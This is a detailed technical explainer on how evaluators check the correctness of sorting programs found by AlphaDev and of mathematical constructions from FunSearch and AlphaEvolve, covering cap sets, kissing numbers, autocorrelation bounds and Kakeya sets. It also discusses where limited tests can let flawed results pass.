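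The tests must include patterns with ties. A program might use one conditional move for "less" and another for "greater". If the two numbers it compares are equal, it performs neither move, and a register may keep an old value that does not belong in the output. Testing only the six strict orders would miss this mistake.

| Numbers to sort | Orders without ties | Orders with ties | Sequences of zeros and ones |
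|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 13 | 8 |
| 4 | 24 | 75 | 16 |
| 5 | 120 | 541 | 32 |
| 6 | 720 | 4,683 | 64 |
| 7 | 5,040 | 47,293 | 128 |
| 8 | 40,320 | 545,835 | 256 |

AlphaDev repeats the test at every turn of every game, so the numbers in the third column soon become a burden. Mankowitz and colleagues found that testing programs that sort six numbers already slowed training considerably.

### Where the zero-one principle breaks down

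The last column of the table comes from a much faster test for sorting networks, which were the best human-designed method for these small sorts. A sorting network is a fixed sequence of comparators, each of which takes the values in two given positions and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. By the zero-one principle, a network that sorts every sequence of zeros and ones sorts every sequence of numbers.

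If a sorting network fails on any input, it also fails on some input of only zeros and ones. Suppose the network puts a 7 ahead of a 4, and we replace every number in the input with 1 if it is at least 7 and with 0 otherwise. A comparator outputs the smaller and the larger of two values, so replacing the numbers before or after it gives the same result. The network therefore puts a 1 ahead of a 0 on the new input.

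A conditional move is more flexible than a comparator because it can copy a value that wasn't part of the comparison. Mankowitz and colleagues give a 26-instruction program that sorts all 16 sequences of four zeros and ones but fails on (4, 3, 2, 1). To choose the first output for inputs (A, B, C, D), the program compares C with the larger of B and D. If C is smaller, it outputs C. Otherwise, it outputs the smallest of A, B and D. This always works for zeros and ones because C can be smaller than another input only if C is 0, the lowest possible value. For (4, 3, 2, 1), C is 2, which is smaller than 3, so the program outputs 2 first. Its full output is (2, 2, 3, 4), which is missing the 1. AlphaDev's evaluator compares the output with the expected sequence, so it would reject this result, but an evaluator that only checked for ascending order would accept it.

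To test programs on only zeros and ones, the researchers restricted which programs they allowed. If the two compared values are equal on any input of zeros and ones, the source and destination of the conditional move must both hold that value. The faulty program breaks this rule when B and C are 1 and D is 0, because it compares two 1s and then copies a 0. Mankowitz and colleagues proved that the zero-one principle holds for every program that obeys the rule. The restriction may exclude some good programs, but it reduced the tests for eight numbers from 545,835 to 256. A variant of AlphaDev then found programs shorter than the human benchmarks by three instructions for six numbers, two for seven and one for eight.

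For ordinary sorting networks the principle holds without restrictions, and a computer can check much larger cases. *Infinity Machine* (2026), which describes an AI agent for research, reports checking a 31-input network on all 2<sup>31</sup> (about 2.1 billion) sequences of zeros and ones. Such a check takes about 8 to 15 seconds. Testing every possible order, including those with ties, would take about 5 × 10<sup>38</sup> runs.

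### The swap move

The program below is one version of AlphaDev's 17-instruction sort for three numbers, rewritten with readable names. A, B and C are the inputs, and the comments give the contents of a register after each step.

```
 1  s  = B
 2  lo = C
 3  hi = C
 4  compare hi with s
 5  if hi >= s:  lo = s        # lo = smaller of B and C
 6  if hi <  s:  hi = s        # hi = larger of B and C
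 7  s  = hi
 8  a  = A
 9  compare s with a
10  if s >= a:   s  = a        # s = smaller of A and hi
11  if s <  a:   hi = a        # hi = largest of the three
12  third output  = hi
13  compare a with lo
14  if a <= lo:  s = lo        # s = middle number
15  if a >  lo:  a = lo        # a = smallest number
16  second output = s
17  first output  = a
```

The ordinary network uses three comparators, and the last one compares *lo* with *s*. A comparator overwrites its values, so the program would first have to copy *s* into a spare register. AlphaDev's program leaves out this copy and instead uses *a*, which still holds A from line 8. If A is no larger than the larger of B and C, *s* and *a* are equal. Otherwise, *s* holds the larger of B and C, and both *s* and *a* are at least as large as *lo*, so the smallest number is *lo* whichever of them the program uses.

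Mankowitz and colleagues call this the AlphaDev swap move and describe it as a change to the last two comparators. B and C now stand for the values that the first comparator has already put in order. The ordinary version's first output is the smallest of A, B and C, while AlphaDev's is the smaller of A and B, which is the same number whenever B ≤ C. Without that precondition the move is wrong. For example, on (3, 2, 1) the last part of the program alone would produce (2, 2, 3).

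The complete program always runs the first comparator, so the precondition always holds and all 13 tests pass. The tests do not cover the last part on its own, so a programmer who reuses it elsewhere must make sure that B ≤ C. AlphaDev found a second shortcut, the copy move, in the program for eight numbers. It computes the smaller of A and C instead of the smallest of A, C and D, which is safe only if D is at least as large as A or C.

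### Instruction counts and running times

Mankowitz and colleagues searched separately for short programs and fast ones, so the lengths and times below can belong to different programs. "VarSort" routines sort any quantity of numbers up to the stated maximum, and VarInt decodes stored integers.

| Routine | AlphaDev's instructions | Human benchmark's instructions | Time saved by AlphaDev's fast version |
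|---|---|---|---|
| Sort 3 | 17 | 18 | – |
| Sort 4 | 28 | 28 | – |
| Sort 5 | 42 | 46 | – |
| VarSort3 | 21 | 33 | 3.9% |
| VarSort4 | 37 | 66 | 5.3% |
| VarSort5 | 63 | 115 | 5.8% |
| VarInt | 27 | 31 | 67% |

For the fixed-length sorts, the researchers used program length as a proxy for speed. Across many correct programs, they found correlations of 0.98 to 1.00 between length and latency when sorting three to seven numbers. For the variable-length sorts, the correlation fell to 0.65, −0.02 and −0.68, the last for VarSort5, where shorter programs tended to be slower. Shortening VarSort5 from 115 instructions to 63 is therefore weak evidence of a speedup, and the researchers measured latency instead.

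### Review and release in the LLVM C++ library

LLVM is an open-source collection of compilers and related tools. Its C++ library, libc++, includes the sorting function that many C++ programs call. The library needs C++ code that compilers can translate for different processors, so the researchers worked out how AlphaDev's assembly programs operated and rewrote them in C++. To sort five numbers, they chose a 43-instruction program over the 42-instruction one because the longer program led to more efficient C++ code.

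Marco Gelmi, one of the paper's lead authors, submitted the change to LLVM in 2022 under the title "Introduce branchless sorting functions for sort3, sort4 and sort5". Mankowitz and colleagues thank L. Dionne and N. Klauser for reviewing the code. LLVM accepted the change, the first to these routines in over a decade. Reviewers could follow the short C++ functions and the reasoning behind them without knowing how AlphaDev had found them. The researchers also published the assembly programs with exhaustive tests. Those tests do not directly cover the library version, because a compiler produces new machine code from the C++. The same input orderings can still test that code, as long as it only copies and compares values.

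The paper reports speed-ups of up to 70% for five numbers and about 1.7% for lists of more than 250,000. The supplement gives the full measurements for three processors and three data types. For five numbers, the new code took 59% to 79% less time than the old code. For 262,144 numbers the changes were much smaller:

| Processor | 32-bit integers | 64-bit integers | Floating-point numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
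| Intel Skylake | 1.0% faster | 1.3% faster | 1.2% slower |
| ARMv8 | 1.7% faster | 0.5% faster | 1.5% faster |
| AMD Zen 2 | no significant change | 2.8% faster | 0.8% faster |

The swap move probably contributed little to the large gains on short lists. Removing one instruction in 18 cannot explain why the time to sort three numbers fell by 49% to 67%. Mankowitz and colleagues credit both the swap move and the switch to branchless code, which avoids the time lost when the processor wrongly predicts the outcome of a comparison. *Applying Sorting Networks to Synthesize Optimized Sorting Libraries* (Codish, Cruz-Filipe and colleagues, 2015) had already used code generated from sorting networks for the smallest pieces of a larger sort, and found significant speed-ups from conditional moves and from the processor's ability to run several instructions at once. The AlphaDev project brought branchless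 routines into libc++, but much of the benefit was available without its discoveries.

### Weaker checks for variable-length sorts, VarInt and hashing

The variable-length sorts contain jumps, because the program has to act differently for different lengths. AlphaDev's VarSort4 sorts the first three numbers and, if there is a fourth, uses a simplified routine to put it in place. The human benchmark uses a separate network for each length. A finite test can still prove such a program correct, with 1 + 3 + 13 + 75 = 92 cases for lengths one to four. The program must compare the length with constants such as 2, but the proof fails if it also compares one of the numbers to be sorted with a constant, because it could then treat 1 and 3 differently for reasons unrelated to their order. The instructions must therefore also be checked for such comparisons.

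VarInt decodes integers in Protocol Buffers, Google's format for storing and sending data. Each byte holds seven bits of the number and one "continuation" bit that shows whether another byte follows. AlphaDev found a way to test and clear this bit with a single addition instead of the usual two instructions. Its program does arithmetic on the values, so testing every order pattern no longer covers all the cases. Mankowitz and colleagues tested it on 80 inputs that cover common uses. Five bytes can carry 35 bits, or about 34 billion values, so the 80 inputs are only a sample, and an incorrect program could pass. AlphaDev's program ran about three times as fast as the human benchmark on inputs with a single value.

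For a competitive programming problem, the researchers again used an exhaustive set of inputs and outputs. AlphaDev's program had 29 instructions and the human one had 13, but AlphaDev's took 12% less time because it replaced multiplications with additions and subtractions.

A hash function turns a piece of data into a short number that a program can use to find the data again. There is no correct output to compare that number with, but a good hash function rarely gives two pieces of data the same number (a *collision*). Some collisions are unavoidable when the output is shorter than the input. *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms* (Mankowitz and Michi, 2023) reports that AlphaDev found a function for inputs of 9 to 16 bytes that was 30% faster, and that Google released it in Abseil, its open-source C++ library. Sixteen bytes can take 2<sup>128</sup> values, far more than any test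 can cover, so testers can only count collisions on chosen data. A function that does well on that data may do badly on other data. The paper gives no figure for collisions.

### Faster and shorter programs from other methods

Soon after the *Nature* paper appeared, Cassio Neri, an independent researcher, published a plain C++ function for sorting three numbers that ran faster than AlphaDev's program. In *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (2023), he timed both on 32,768 inputs drawn at random from the 13 patterns. AlphaDev's program took 6% to 29% longer, depending on the processor and compiler. Recent compilers turned his function into 18 instructions, one more than AlphaDev's, so a shorter program is not always faster, even for three numbers. Neri thinks it very likely that someone had written the function before. *Faster Sorting Beyond DeepMind's AlphaDev*, by the company Mimicry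 AI, describes a three-number sort with nine instructions that each process several values at once. By the company's own measurements, it took 13% to 41% less time than AlphaDev's on most processors and 9% more on one.

Neri also challenged Mankowitz and colleagues' claim to have proved by brute force that no program shorter than 17 instructions can sort three numbers. Their search covered a space of roughly 10<sup>32</sup> programs and took more than three days, even with rules that skipped parts of the space. Thirteen tests can prove that one program sorts correctly, but proving a minimum length requires ruling out every shorter program, and the result depends on which instructions those programs may use.

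Neri gave two counterexamples. The first has 14 instructions and uses a loop. It puts the first two numbers in order and compares the larger with the third. If those are out of order, it swaps them and repeats, finishing in at most two passes. The second has 15 instructions and no jumps. It combines the results of three comparisons into a number from 0 to 7 and uses this to look up each input's final position in a small table in memory. Both use instructions outside the three kinds found in the fixed-length sorts, so the claim may well hold for programs limited to those three kinds.

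The 15-instruction program also has a flaw that testing the 13 patterns can miss. It uses unsigned comparison, so it treats −1 as a very large positive number and turns (−1, 0, 1) into (0, 1, −1). If the tester represents the patterns with the numbers 1, 2 and 3, the program passes all 13 tests. Passing them proves the program correct only if it compares numbers the way the tester does.

In *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels*, Ullrich and Hack (2025) of Saarland University replaced AlphaDev's learned search with a systematic one. They used A*, a standard search method that explores the most promising partial solutions first, and added rules for discarding partial programs. Some of these rules never discard a shortest solution, while others may discard one but make the search faster. On a notebook computer, their search was about a hundred times faster than AlphaDev, which had run on a cluster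 of Google's AI chips. Ullrich and Hack could also list every correct program for sorting three numbers within their instruction set. They established the minimum program length for four numbers, a case where Mankowitz and colleagues had considered brute force infeasible.

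## Checking mathematical constructions one object at a time

A sorting program or a matrix multiplication scheme has to work for every input, so its evaluator relies on an argument that a limited number of checks covers them all. Most of the mathematical results from FunSearch and AlphaEvolve are easier to check. They are *constructions*, meaning single explicit objects such as a set of points, and the evaluator only has to test whether the object meets the definition. The result holds even if the program that produced the object is unreadable or useless for any other case.

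### FunSearch's skeleton for cap sets

A cap set is a set of points with no three in a line. Each point has n coordinates, all 0, 1 or 2, and the arithmetic wraps around so that 2 + 1 = 0. Lines wrap around too, so in two dimensions (0,1), (1,2) and (2,0) form a line. Three different points lie on a line exactly when they add up to zero in every coordinate.

Mathematicians want to know the size of the largest cap set in each dimension, and they have exact answers only up to six dimensions. In eight dimensions there are 3<sup>8</sup> = 6,561 points to choose from. Romera-Paredes and colleagues estimate the search space at around 3<sup>1,600</sup>, so no computer can try every set. They gave FunSearch a program of roughly this form:

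```
function solve(n):                    # written by people, never changes
    points = all points with n coordinates from {0, 1, 2}
    sort points by priority(point, n), highest first
    chosen = empty set
    for each point in points:
        if point does not complete a line with two chosen points:
            add point to chosen
    return chosen

function priority(point, n):          # the only part FunSearch rewrites
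    return 0
```

At the start, the priority function gives every point the same number. For each new version, the evaluator runs the whole program, checks the set it builds, and returns the set's size. If the user wants a function that works in several dimensions, the evaluator runs the program in each and combines the sizes into one score.

The skeleton never adds a point that would complete a line, so even a nonsensical priority function produces a valid cap set, though probably a small one. It also does not exclude any cap set. If a priority function ranked the members of the largest cap set above all other points, the program would pick them first. Earlier computer searches had covered only part of the space, and the previous record in eight dimensions came from a complicated way of combining smaller cap sets.

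### The 512-point cap set

FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, where the previous record was 496. Testing every group of three points would take about 22 million checks, but there is a shortcut. Any two points x and y determine the third point on their line, which is −(x + y). For example, the third point for (0,1,2,0,0,1,1,2) and (1,1,0,0,2,2,1,0) is (2,1,1,0,1,0,1,1). The evaluator can therefore go through the pairs, work out the third point for each and look it up in the set:

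```
function evaluate(set):
    for each pair of different points x, y in set:
        if -(x + y) is in set:
            return INVALID
    return number of points in set
```

A set of 512 points has 512 × 511 / 2 = 130,816 pairs, and each pair determines a third point that would complete a line. If none of these third points is in the set, the set is a cap set. Computing them all takes about a million additions of very small whole numbers, with no rounding, which a laptop can do almost instantly.

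Finding the set was much harder. Only four of 140 FunSearch runs reached 512 points.

The program that generates the set is short enough to read. Romera-Paredes and colleagues noticed that the priority of a point depends on whether the same number appears in mirrored positions, counted from the front and from the back. They simplified the program by hand into an explicit description of the set. Some of the set's properties resemble those of the Hill cap, the 112-point set that is the largest possible in six dimensions. Checking the set does not require this analysis, but the pattern would have been much harder to see in a bare list of 512 points.

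### From one set to a bound for every dimension

Mathematicians also study how fast the largest cap sets grow as the number of dimensions increases. If c<sub>n</sub> is the size of the largest cap set in n dimensions, the *capacity* is the upper limit of c<sub>n</sub><sup>1/n</sup> over all n. It is the factor by which that size grows per dimension in the long run.

A single cap set gives a lower bound on the capacity. Concatenating the coordinates of every point in one cap set with those of every point in another produces a larger cap set in more dimensions. The 512-point set therefore gives a set of 512<sup>2</sup> points in 16 dimensions, 512<sup>3</sup> in 24, and so on, which proves that the capacity is at least 512<sup>1/8</sup>, or about 2.181. Mathematicians had already proved a lower bound of 2.2180 by other means, so the record set in eight dimensions does not improve it.

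The better bounds come from *admissible sets*, which are recipes for combining small cap sets into large ones more efficiently. An admissible set consists of strings of 0s, 1s and 2s of length n that meet three conditions:

- Every string has the same number w of non-zero entries.
- No two strings have their non-zero entries in exactly the same positions.
- For any three strings, there is a position where their entries are 0, 1 and 2 in some order, or two 0s and one other number.

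The evaluator can check all three conditions directly, and a theorem people had already proved converts the set into a bound on the capacity.

FunSearch again evolved only a priority function. For n = 12 and w = 7, it found an admissible set of 792 strings, the largest size possible, which raised the lower bound on the cap set capacity from 2.2180 to 2.2184. This problem was easier than finding the 512-point cap set. Every run improved on the previous bound, and 60% found a full-size set.

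Reading the program led to a larger improvement. The researchers saw that the priority function treated the 12 positions as four groups of three. They then checked that the set stays the same if the three positions in any group rotate. Next they had FunSearch search only for sets with this kind of symmetry, which are much rarer, so the search could handle longer strings:

| String length n | Non-zero entries w | Strings found | Largest possible number | Capacity is at least |
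|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 7 | 792 | 792 | 2.2184 |
| 15 | 10 | 3,003 | 3,003 | 2.2195 |
| 24 | 17 | 237,984 | 346,104 | 2.2202 |

The symmetry was a guess about where good sets might be. A bad guess would have wasted the search, but it could not have made an invalid set pass the check. Romera-Paredes and colleagues describe the result as the largest improvement to this bound in 20 years. The new bound is still far below the best upper bound, 2.756.

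### AlphaEvolve's search mode

A FunSearch program builds one object by a fixed procedure, while a program in AlphaEvolve's search mode tries to improve the best object found so far. The evaluator scores the search program by the best object it returns. Early in a run, the successful programs make large gains from random or simple starting points, and later ones make small adjustments to objects that are already good.

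A program can use any method, including numerical routines that aren't guaranteed to find an answer, because the evaluator inspects only the final object. But a program that searches for an object may reveal little about the object's structure. Google DeepMind suggests that programs that build an object directly suit highly symmetric problems, while search programs suit irregular ones.

This arrangement also makes weak language models useful. Georgiev and colleagues compared a cheap model with an expensive one on an inequality described below. The cheap model needed about twice as many calls but still beat the published record for less money, a few dollars in total. On a harder problem, the cheap model could not find the most elaborate constructions.

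### The 593 spheres in 11 dimensions

The kissing number is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. If the spheres have radius 1 and the central one sits at the origin, each outer sphere's centre is at distance 2 from the origin, so a list of directions is enough to specify an arrangement. Two outer spheres don't overlap if their centres are at least 2 apart, which means their directions differ by at least 60 degrees.

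Georgiev and colleagues fixed the number of spheres and gave each arrangement a continuous score. Counting valid spheres would have given the search very little guidance, because an almost valid arrangement would score the same as a hopeless one. The score is a loss that adds a penalty of 2 − d for each pair of centres at a distance d less than 2. A loss of zero means that the arrangement is valid.

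Because computers round the coordinates, even a correct arrangement may show a tiny positive loss if some spheres touch exactly. Georgiev and colleagues considered a loss below about 10<sup>−20</sup> small enough to move on to a separate proof that an exact arrangement exists nearby.

For 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve found 593 points with whole-number coordinates, one more than the previous record of 592. Google DeepMind proved that the arrangement is valid using a short lemma. If the distance between any two points is at least as large as the length of the longest point (its distance from the origin), the directions of the points form a valid arrangement. The proof starts from the formula for the distance between two points x and y:

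|x − y|<sup>2</sup> = |x|<sup>2</sup> + |y|<sup>2</sup> − 2 x·y

By assumption, the left-hand side is at least as large as both |x|<sup>2</sup> and |y|<sup>2</sup>. Rearranging gives

2 x·y ≤ the smaller of |x|<sup>2</sup> and |y|<sup>2</sup> ≤ |x| |y|

Since x·y equals |x| |y| times the cosine of the angle between the points, the cosine is at most 1/2, so the angle is at least 60 degrees. The points do not need to have equal lengths, which matters because moving a point to whole-number coordinates usually changes its length slightly.

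The evaluator then needs only whole-number arithmetic:

```
function evaluate(points):            # 11 whole numbers per point
    if any point is all zeros:
        return INVALID
    longest = largest squared length of any point
    for each pair of points x, y:
        if squared distance from x to y < longest:
            return INVALID
    return number of points
```

The 593 points form 593 × 592 / 2 = 175,528 pairs, and checking each pair takes 32 additions, subtractions and multiplications, or under six million in total. The coordinates can be large, but software can multiply whole numbers of any size exactly.

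The check cannot approve a false arrangement, but it can reject a correct one. In the plane, exactly six circles fit around a seventh, with angles of 60 degrees between neighbours. No two points with whole-number coordinates form an angle of exactly 60 degrees, so this evaluator could never certify more than five.

An evaluator with a small tolerance would make the opposite mistake and accept an invalid construction. *Structure of kissing arrangements in R^12* (2026) reports 842 directions in 12 dimensions whose closest pair has a cosine of 0.5009 (an angle of about 59.94 degrees), above the limit of 0.5 (60 degrees). The researchers have been unable to turn this into a valid arrangement, and 841 is the most they have confirmed. An evaluator that accepted cosines up to 0.501 would have certified 842 as a record.

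### A step function that proves a bound

Some of AlphaEvolve's constructions are functions, which have infinitely many values. Georgiev and colleagues chose a type of function for which a finite check is still exact.

The first autocorrelation inequality concerns the *self-convolution* of a function f:

(f ∗ f)(t) = ∫ f(x) f(t − x) dx

Suppose f is the probability density of a random number between −1/4 and 1/4. Then f ∗ f is the density of the sum of two such numbers drawn independently. The problem is to choose f so that the peak of f ∗ f is as low as possible. If the integral of f is not 1, one divides the peak by the square of the integral. The lowest attainable value is a constant that also matters for sets of whole numbers whose sums rarely coincide.

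Every non-negative function f gives an upper bound on the constant, because the constant cannot be larger than the value that f achieves. The difficulty is finding the peak of f ∗ f exactly. An evaluator that sampled only some values of t could miss a high, narrow peak between them.

AlphaEvolve searched only among *step functions*, which are constant on each of n equal intervals. Two steps of f contribute a triangle to f ∗ f, which rises in a straight line and falls in a straight line. Every triangle starts, peaks and ends at a multiple of the step width. Between neighbouring multiples, f ∗ f is therefore a straight line, and its highest value must be at one of them. If the steps have heights a<sub>1</sub> to a<sub>n</sub>, the value achieved by f is

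2n × (largest of the sums S<sub>k</sub>) / (a<sub>1</sub> + … + a<sub>n</sub>)<sup>2</sup>

where S<sub>k</sub> is the sum of all products a<sub>i</sub>a<sub>j</sub> with i + j = k.

With two steps of heights 2 and 1, the sums are 2 × 2 = 4, 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4, and 1 × 1 = 1. The value is 4 × 4 / 3<sup>2</sup> = 16/9, or about 1.78, which proves that the constant is at most 1.78. A flat function, with both heights equal, gives a weaker bound of 2.

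The same check works for longer lists of heights. AlphaEvolve's first record had 600 steps, so the evaluator has to compare 1,199 sums made from 360,000 products. It also has to check that no height is negative. A computer stores each height as a fraction, so it can do the whole calculation exactly if the programmer wants a rigorous result.

Mathematicians once conjectured that the constant was π/2, about 1.5708, because a simple formula achieves that value. Step functions with as few as ten intervals disproved this. A numerical search had lowered the bound to 1.5099 before AlphaEvolve found a 600-step function that lowered it to 1.5053. Georgiev and colleagues later gave AlphaEvolve a specialised optimisation method from the literature, and it reached 1.5032.

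The check certifies a number, but people still have to match it to the right statement. A related inequality allows f to be negative. In the white paper, Google DeepMind stated it using the largest absolute value of f ∗ f and reported that AlphaEvolve had improved the bound from 1.4581 to 1.4557. Georgiev and colleagues assign both figures to a different inequality, which uses the highest value of f ∗ f instead of the largest absolute value. For the inequality in the white paper, they give a bound of 1.4688.

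### One-sided bounds

A construction proves a one-sided bound. The 593 points prove that the kissing number in 11 dimensions is at least 593, but ruling out 594 would require an argument about every possible arrangement.

Georgiev and colleagues had no framework for using AlphaEvolve to prove strong upper bounds on kissing numbers. Such bounds come from methods that mathematicians have developed over decades, and they often leave a wide gap:

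| Quantity | Best construction before | FunSearch or AlphaEvolve | What constructions prove | Proven limit on the other side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap set capacity | 2.2180 | 2.2202 | At least this much | At most 2.756 |
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions | 592 | 593 | At least this much | At most 868 |
| First autocorrelation constant | 1.5099 | 1.5032 | At most this much | At least 1.28 |
| Second autocorrelation constant | 0.8892 | 0.961 | At least this much | At most 1 |
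| Erdős's minimum overlap constant | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | At most this much | At least 0.379005 |
| Difference bases | 2.6571 | 2.6390 | At most this much | At least 2.434 |

The size of an improvement does not affect its validity. For example, the new bound for the minimum overlap problem, which concerns splitting a set of whole numbers into two halves, differs from the old one by three millionths.

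A long-standing record may still be beatable. According to *Conic optimization for extremal geometry* (2025), mathematicians widely believed that the lower bounds in the standard reference book on kissing numbers were the true values. New constructions have since beaten some of them. The exact kissing number is known only in dimensions 1 to 4, 8 and 24.

### What a failed search means

A search that fails to find a better object, or a counterexample to a conjecture, does not prove that none exists. For example, if each of FunSearch's 140 runs had a 4 in 140 chance of finding the 512-point cap set, a team that stopped after 20 runs would have had a 56% chance of missing it.

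Another example is the difference basis, a set of whole numbers such that every number from 1 to n is the difference between two members. Mathematicians want small sets that cover the numbers up to a large n, and measure them by the square of the set's size divided by n. The previous record used 128 numbers to cover everything up to 6,166, which gives 128<sup>2</sup>/6,166 = 2.6571. An evaluator can confirm this by computing the 8,128 differences and checking that they include every number from 1 to 6,166.

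AlphaEvolve could not beat this record without help. Georgiev and colleagues then gave it code for generating Singer difference sets, a known construction, and it reached 2.6390. A better set existed, so the first attempt had failed because of where the search started.

In *New lower bounds for kissing numbers in dimensions 25–31*, Takhanov and Yun (2026) tried to add spheres to the best known arrangements in those dimensions, which came from the reinforcement-learning system PackingStar. Each arrangement consists of a large fixed part and a smaller block that does not touch it, so they rotated the block slightly and searched for gaps. They found room for more spheres in dimensions 26 to 29 but not in 25, 30 and 31. They noted that these failures did not rule out gaps, and then improved the bounds in all three dimensions by other means.

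Takhanov and Yun's solution in 25 dimensions is short enough to check by hand. It starts from the 196,560 spheres that fit in 24 dimensions and replaces 496 of them with two copies each, one tilted up and one tilted down into the extra dimension by a height h. This gives 197,056 spheres, and adding one at the very top and one at the very bottom brings the total to 197,058. No two spheres may have a cosine above 1/2. The top and bottom spheres have a cosine of h with the nearest tilted copies, so h can be at most 1/2. Two copies of the same sphere have a cosine of 1 − 2h<sup>2</sup>, so h must be at least 1/2. Setting h to 1/2 satisfies both conditions, and the other pairs also stay within the limit. The rotation search could not have found this arrangement, because rotating the block leaves the angles within it unchanged, and this arrangement requires changing them.

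The argument also replaces a check of about 19 billion pairs. In other dimensions, where the coordinates are numerical, Takhanov and Yun calculated an upper limit on the rounding error. In their rotated arrangements, the largest cosine between the fixed part and the block is below about 0.49999999. The margin below 0.5 is larger than the error, so the proof doesn't need whole-number coordinates.

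Failed searches can still be informative. Georgiev and colleagues suggest labelling some inequalities "AlphaEvolve-hard" to help mathematicians decide which problems need new ideas. The label would describe how difficult a problem is for one method, but would not be enough to settle it.

### Results from 67 problems

On the 67 problems that Georgiev and colleagues tried, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in most cases, improved on it in several and fell short in others.

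These results are not a success rate on open problems, because the list includes problems that mathematicians had already solved, where the best possible outcome is to match the known answer. Some problems, such as those on Kakeya and Nikodym sets, require a general formula, which checking individual examples cannot prove.

The researchers usually set up a problem in a few hours or less. They found that AlphaEvolve did best on problems that were within reach of current mathematics but that nobody had spent enough time on. It always did much better when the person writing the prompt was an expert in the problem. They acknowledged that traditional methods could probably have produced some of the improvements.

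### Records that have since fallen

Several of AlphaEvolve's records from May 2025 were soon beaten. One was its bound of 0.8962 for the second autocorrelation constant, which measures how closely f ∗ f can resemble a flat block. Boyer and Li raised the bound to 0.9016 with gradient-based methods, which repeatedly adjust the heights of all the steps in f in the direction that improves the score. Georgiev and colleagues then ran AlphaEvolve for longer. AlphaEvolve also adopted gradient-based methods and reached 0.961 with a function of 50,000 steps. They expect that more steps would improve the bound further.

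The record in 11 dimensions has since risen from 593 to at least 604. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (2026) describes EinsteinArena, a platform where AI agents submit solutions and build on each other's work. EinsteinArena scores submissions with the same sum of penalties that AlphaEvolve used. The organisers first asked for 594 points and later raised the target to 604, which the agents reached. *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions* (2026) reports that The Station, another environment for AI agents, later produced exact 604-point arrangements. The upper bound is 868, so larger arrangements may exist.

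People working without AlphaEvolve soon overtook its result on sums and differences. For a set U of whole numbers, U + U is the set of all sums of two members and U − U is the set of all differences. The problem concerns how much larger a set of differences can be than the corresponding set of sums, and a constant between 1 and 4/3 measures this. A theorem from before AlphaEvolve turns any suitable finite set U into a lower bound on the constant:

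1 + log(|U − U| / |U + U|) / log(2 max(U) + 1)

Here |U| is the number of members of U, and max(U) is the largest member. The set must contain 0 and no negative numbers, and |U − U| must be at most 2 max(U) + 1. For the set {0, 1, 3}, the evaluator only has to count six distinct sums and seven distinct differences to establish a bound of 1 + log(7/6)/log 7, or about 1.079.

The best bound before AlphaEvolve was 1.1446. AlphaEvolve raised it to 1.1479 with a set of 2,003 numbers, then to 1.1584 with a set of 54,265 numbers. Within weeks, Robert Gerbicz raised it to 1.17305, and Fan Zheng then raised it to 1.17308. Gerbicz's set has more than 10<sup>43,000</sup> members, too many for any computer to list, so he described the set mathematically and calculated the number of sums and differences with formulas. AlphaEvolve's evaluator counted the members of an explicit list, which limited it to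 sets small enough to list.

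## Proving a formula that was only checked on examples

Many mathematical problems cover infinitely many cases. For example, a researcher may want a rule that builds a good object for every prime number. An evaluator can run a program at 20 primes and check each object exactly, but this proves the result only for those 20. Covering every prime requires a general proof. The researchers who worked with AlphaEvolve obtained some of these proofs from other AI systems and wrote others themselves.

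### Generalizer mode

In search mode, an AlphaEvolve program looks for one good object of a fixed size. Georgiev and colleagues also used a *generalizer mode*, in which the program takes any size as input and must return an object of that size. The evaluator runs the program at many sizes, adjusts each result for size and averages them. A program that does well at only one size scores badly, so the search favours rules that apply widely.

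The researchers got better rules by showing AlphaEvolve the best earlier objects only for small sizes. This restriction seemed to encourage simple patterns.

### A tiling rule for perfect squares

Problem 6 of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad shows how a rule can hold at every tested size and fail elsewhere. The task is to place as few rectangular tiles as possible on a 2025×2025 grid so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square. An easy arrangement for an n×n grid takes 2n − 2 tiles, here 4,048. But when n is a perfect square, the minimum is n + 2√n − 3, which gives 2,112 for 2025 = 45<sup>2</sup>.

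The evaluator counted the tiles and added a penalty for each row or column with the wrong number of uncovered squares, and overlapping tiles made the penalty infinite. The prompt asked for a rule that worked for all n, but the evaluator tested only perfect squares. AlphaEvolve found optimal arrangements for these, sometimes with a program that generated them directly and sometimes with one that worked for no clear reason. The researchers then tested one of the programs on every size. It was optimal for some other values of n but inconsistent. The best general arrangement follows a slightly different pattern, which the score did not reward.

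Even for perfect squares, the arrangement proves only that 2,112 tiles are enough. Proving that fewer tiles won't work is the harder half of the problem, and AlphaEvolve cannot currently do that. The researchers could call its arrangements optimal only because the minimum was already known.

### Kakeya sets in three dimensions

For Kakeya sets, the researchers went from tested examples to a general proof. The points here have three coordinates between 0 and p − 1, where p is a prime and the arithmetic wraps around at p, so every line has p points. The aim is again the smallest set with a line in every direction. A minimal generalizer-mode evaluator looks like this:

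```
function evaluate(program):
    total = 0
    for each prime p in a fixed list:
        K = run(program, p)
        for each direction v:
            if no line in direction v lies entirely in K:
                return INVALID
        total = total + (number of points in K) / p^3
    return total / (number of primes in the list)    # smaller is better
```

For p = 13 there are 183 directions with 169 parallel lines each, so the check takes at most about 400,000 look-ups.

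One of AlphaEvolve's constructions is for primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Let S be the set of squares modulo p, including 0, and let g = (p − 1)/4. The main part of the construction contains the point (x, y, z) if both of these numbers are in S:

y + x<sup>2</sup> + g + z  and  y + x<sup>2</sup> + g − z

The construction also includes the points with x = 0 where either y + z<sup>2</sup> is in S or z = 0.

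A short calculation shows why the set contains the required lines. Consider a line that starts at (0, y<sub>0</sub>, z<sub>0</sub>) and moves by (1, b, c) at each step. After t steps, the two numbers are

t<sup>2</sup> + (b + c)t + (y<sub>0</sub> + g + z<sub>0</sub>)  and  t<sup>2</sup> + (b − c)t + (y<sub>0</sub> + g − z<sub>0</sub>)

One can choose y<sub>0</sub> and z<sub>0</sub> so that the terms in the last brackets equal (b + c)<sup>2</sup>/4 and (b − c)<sup>2</sup>/4. The expressions are then the squares of t + (b + c)/2 and t + (b − c)/2, so they are in S for every t and the whole line lies in the set. The extra points supply the remaining directions, in which x does not change. The calculation holds for infinitely many primes, while the evaluator can only test the ones on its list.

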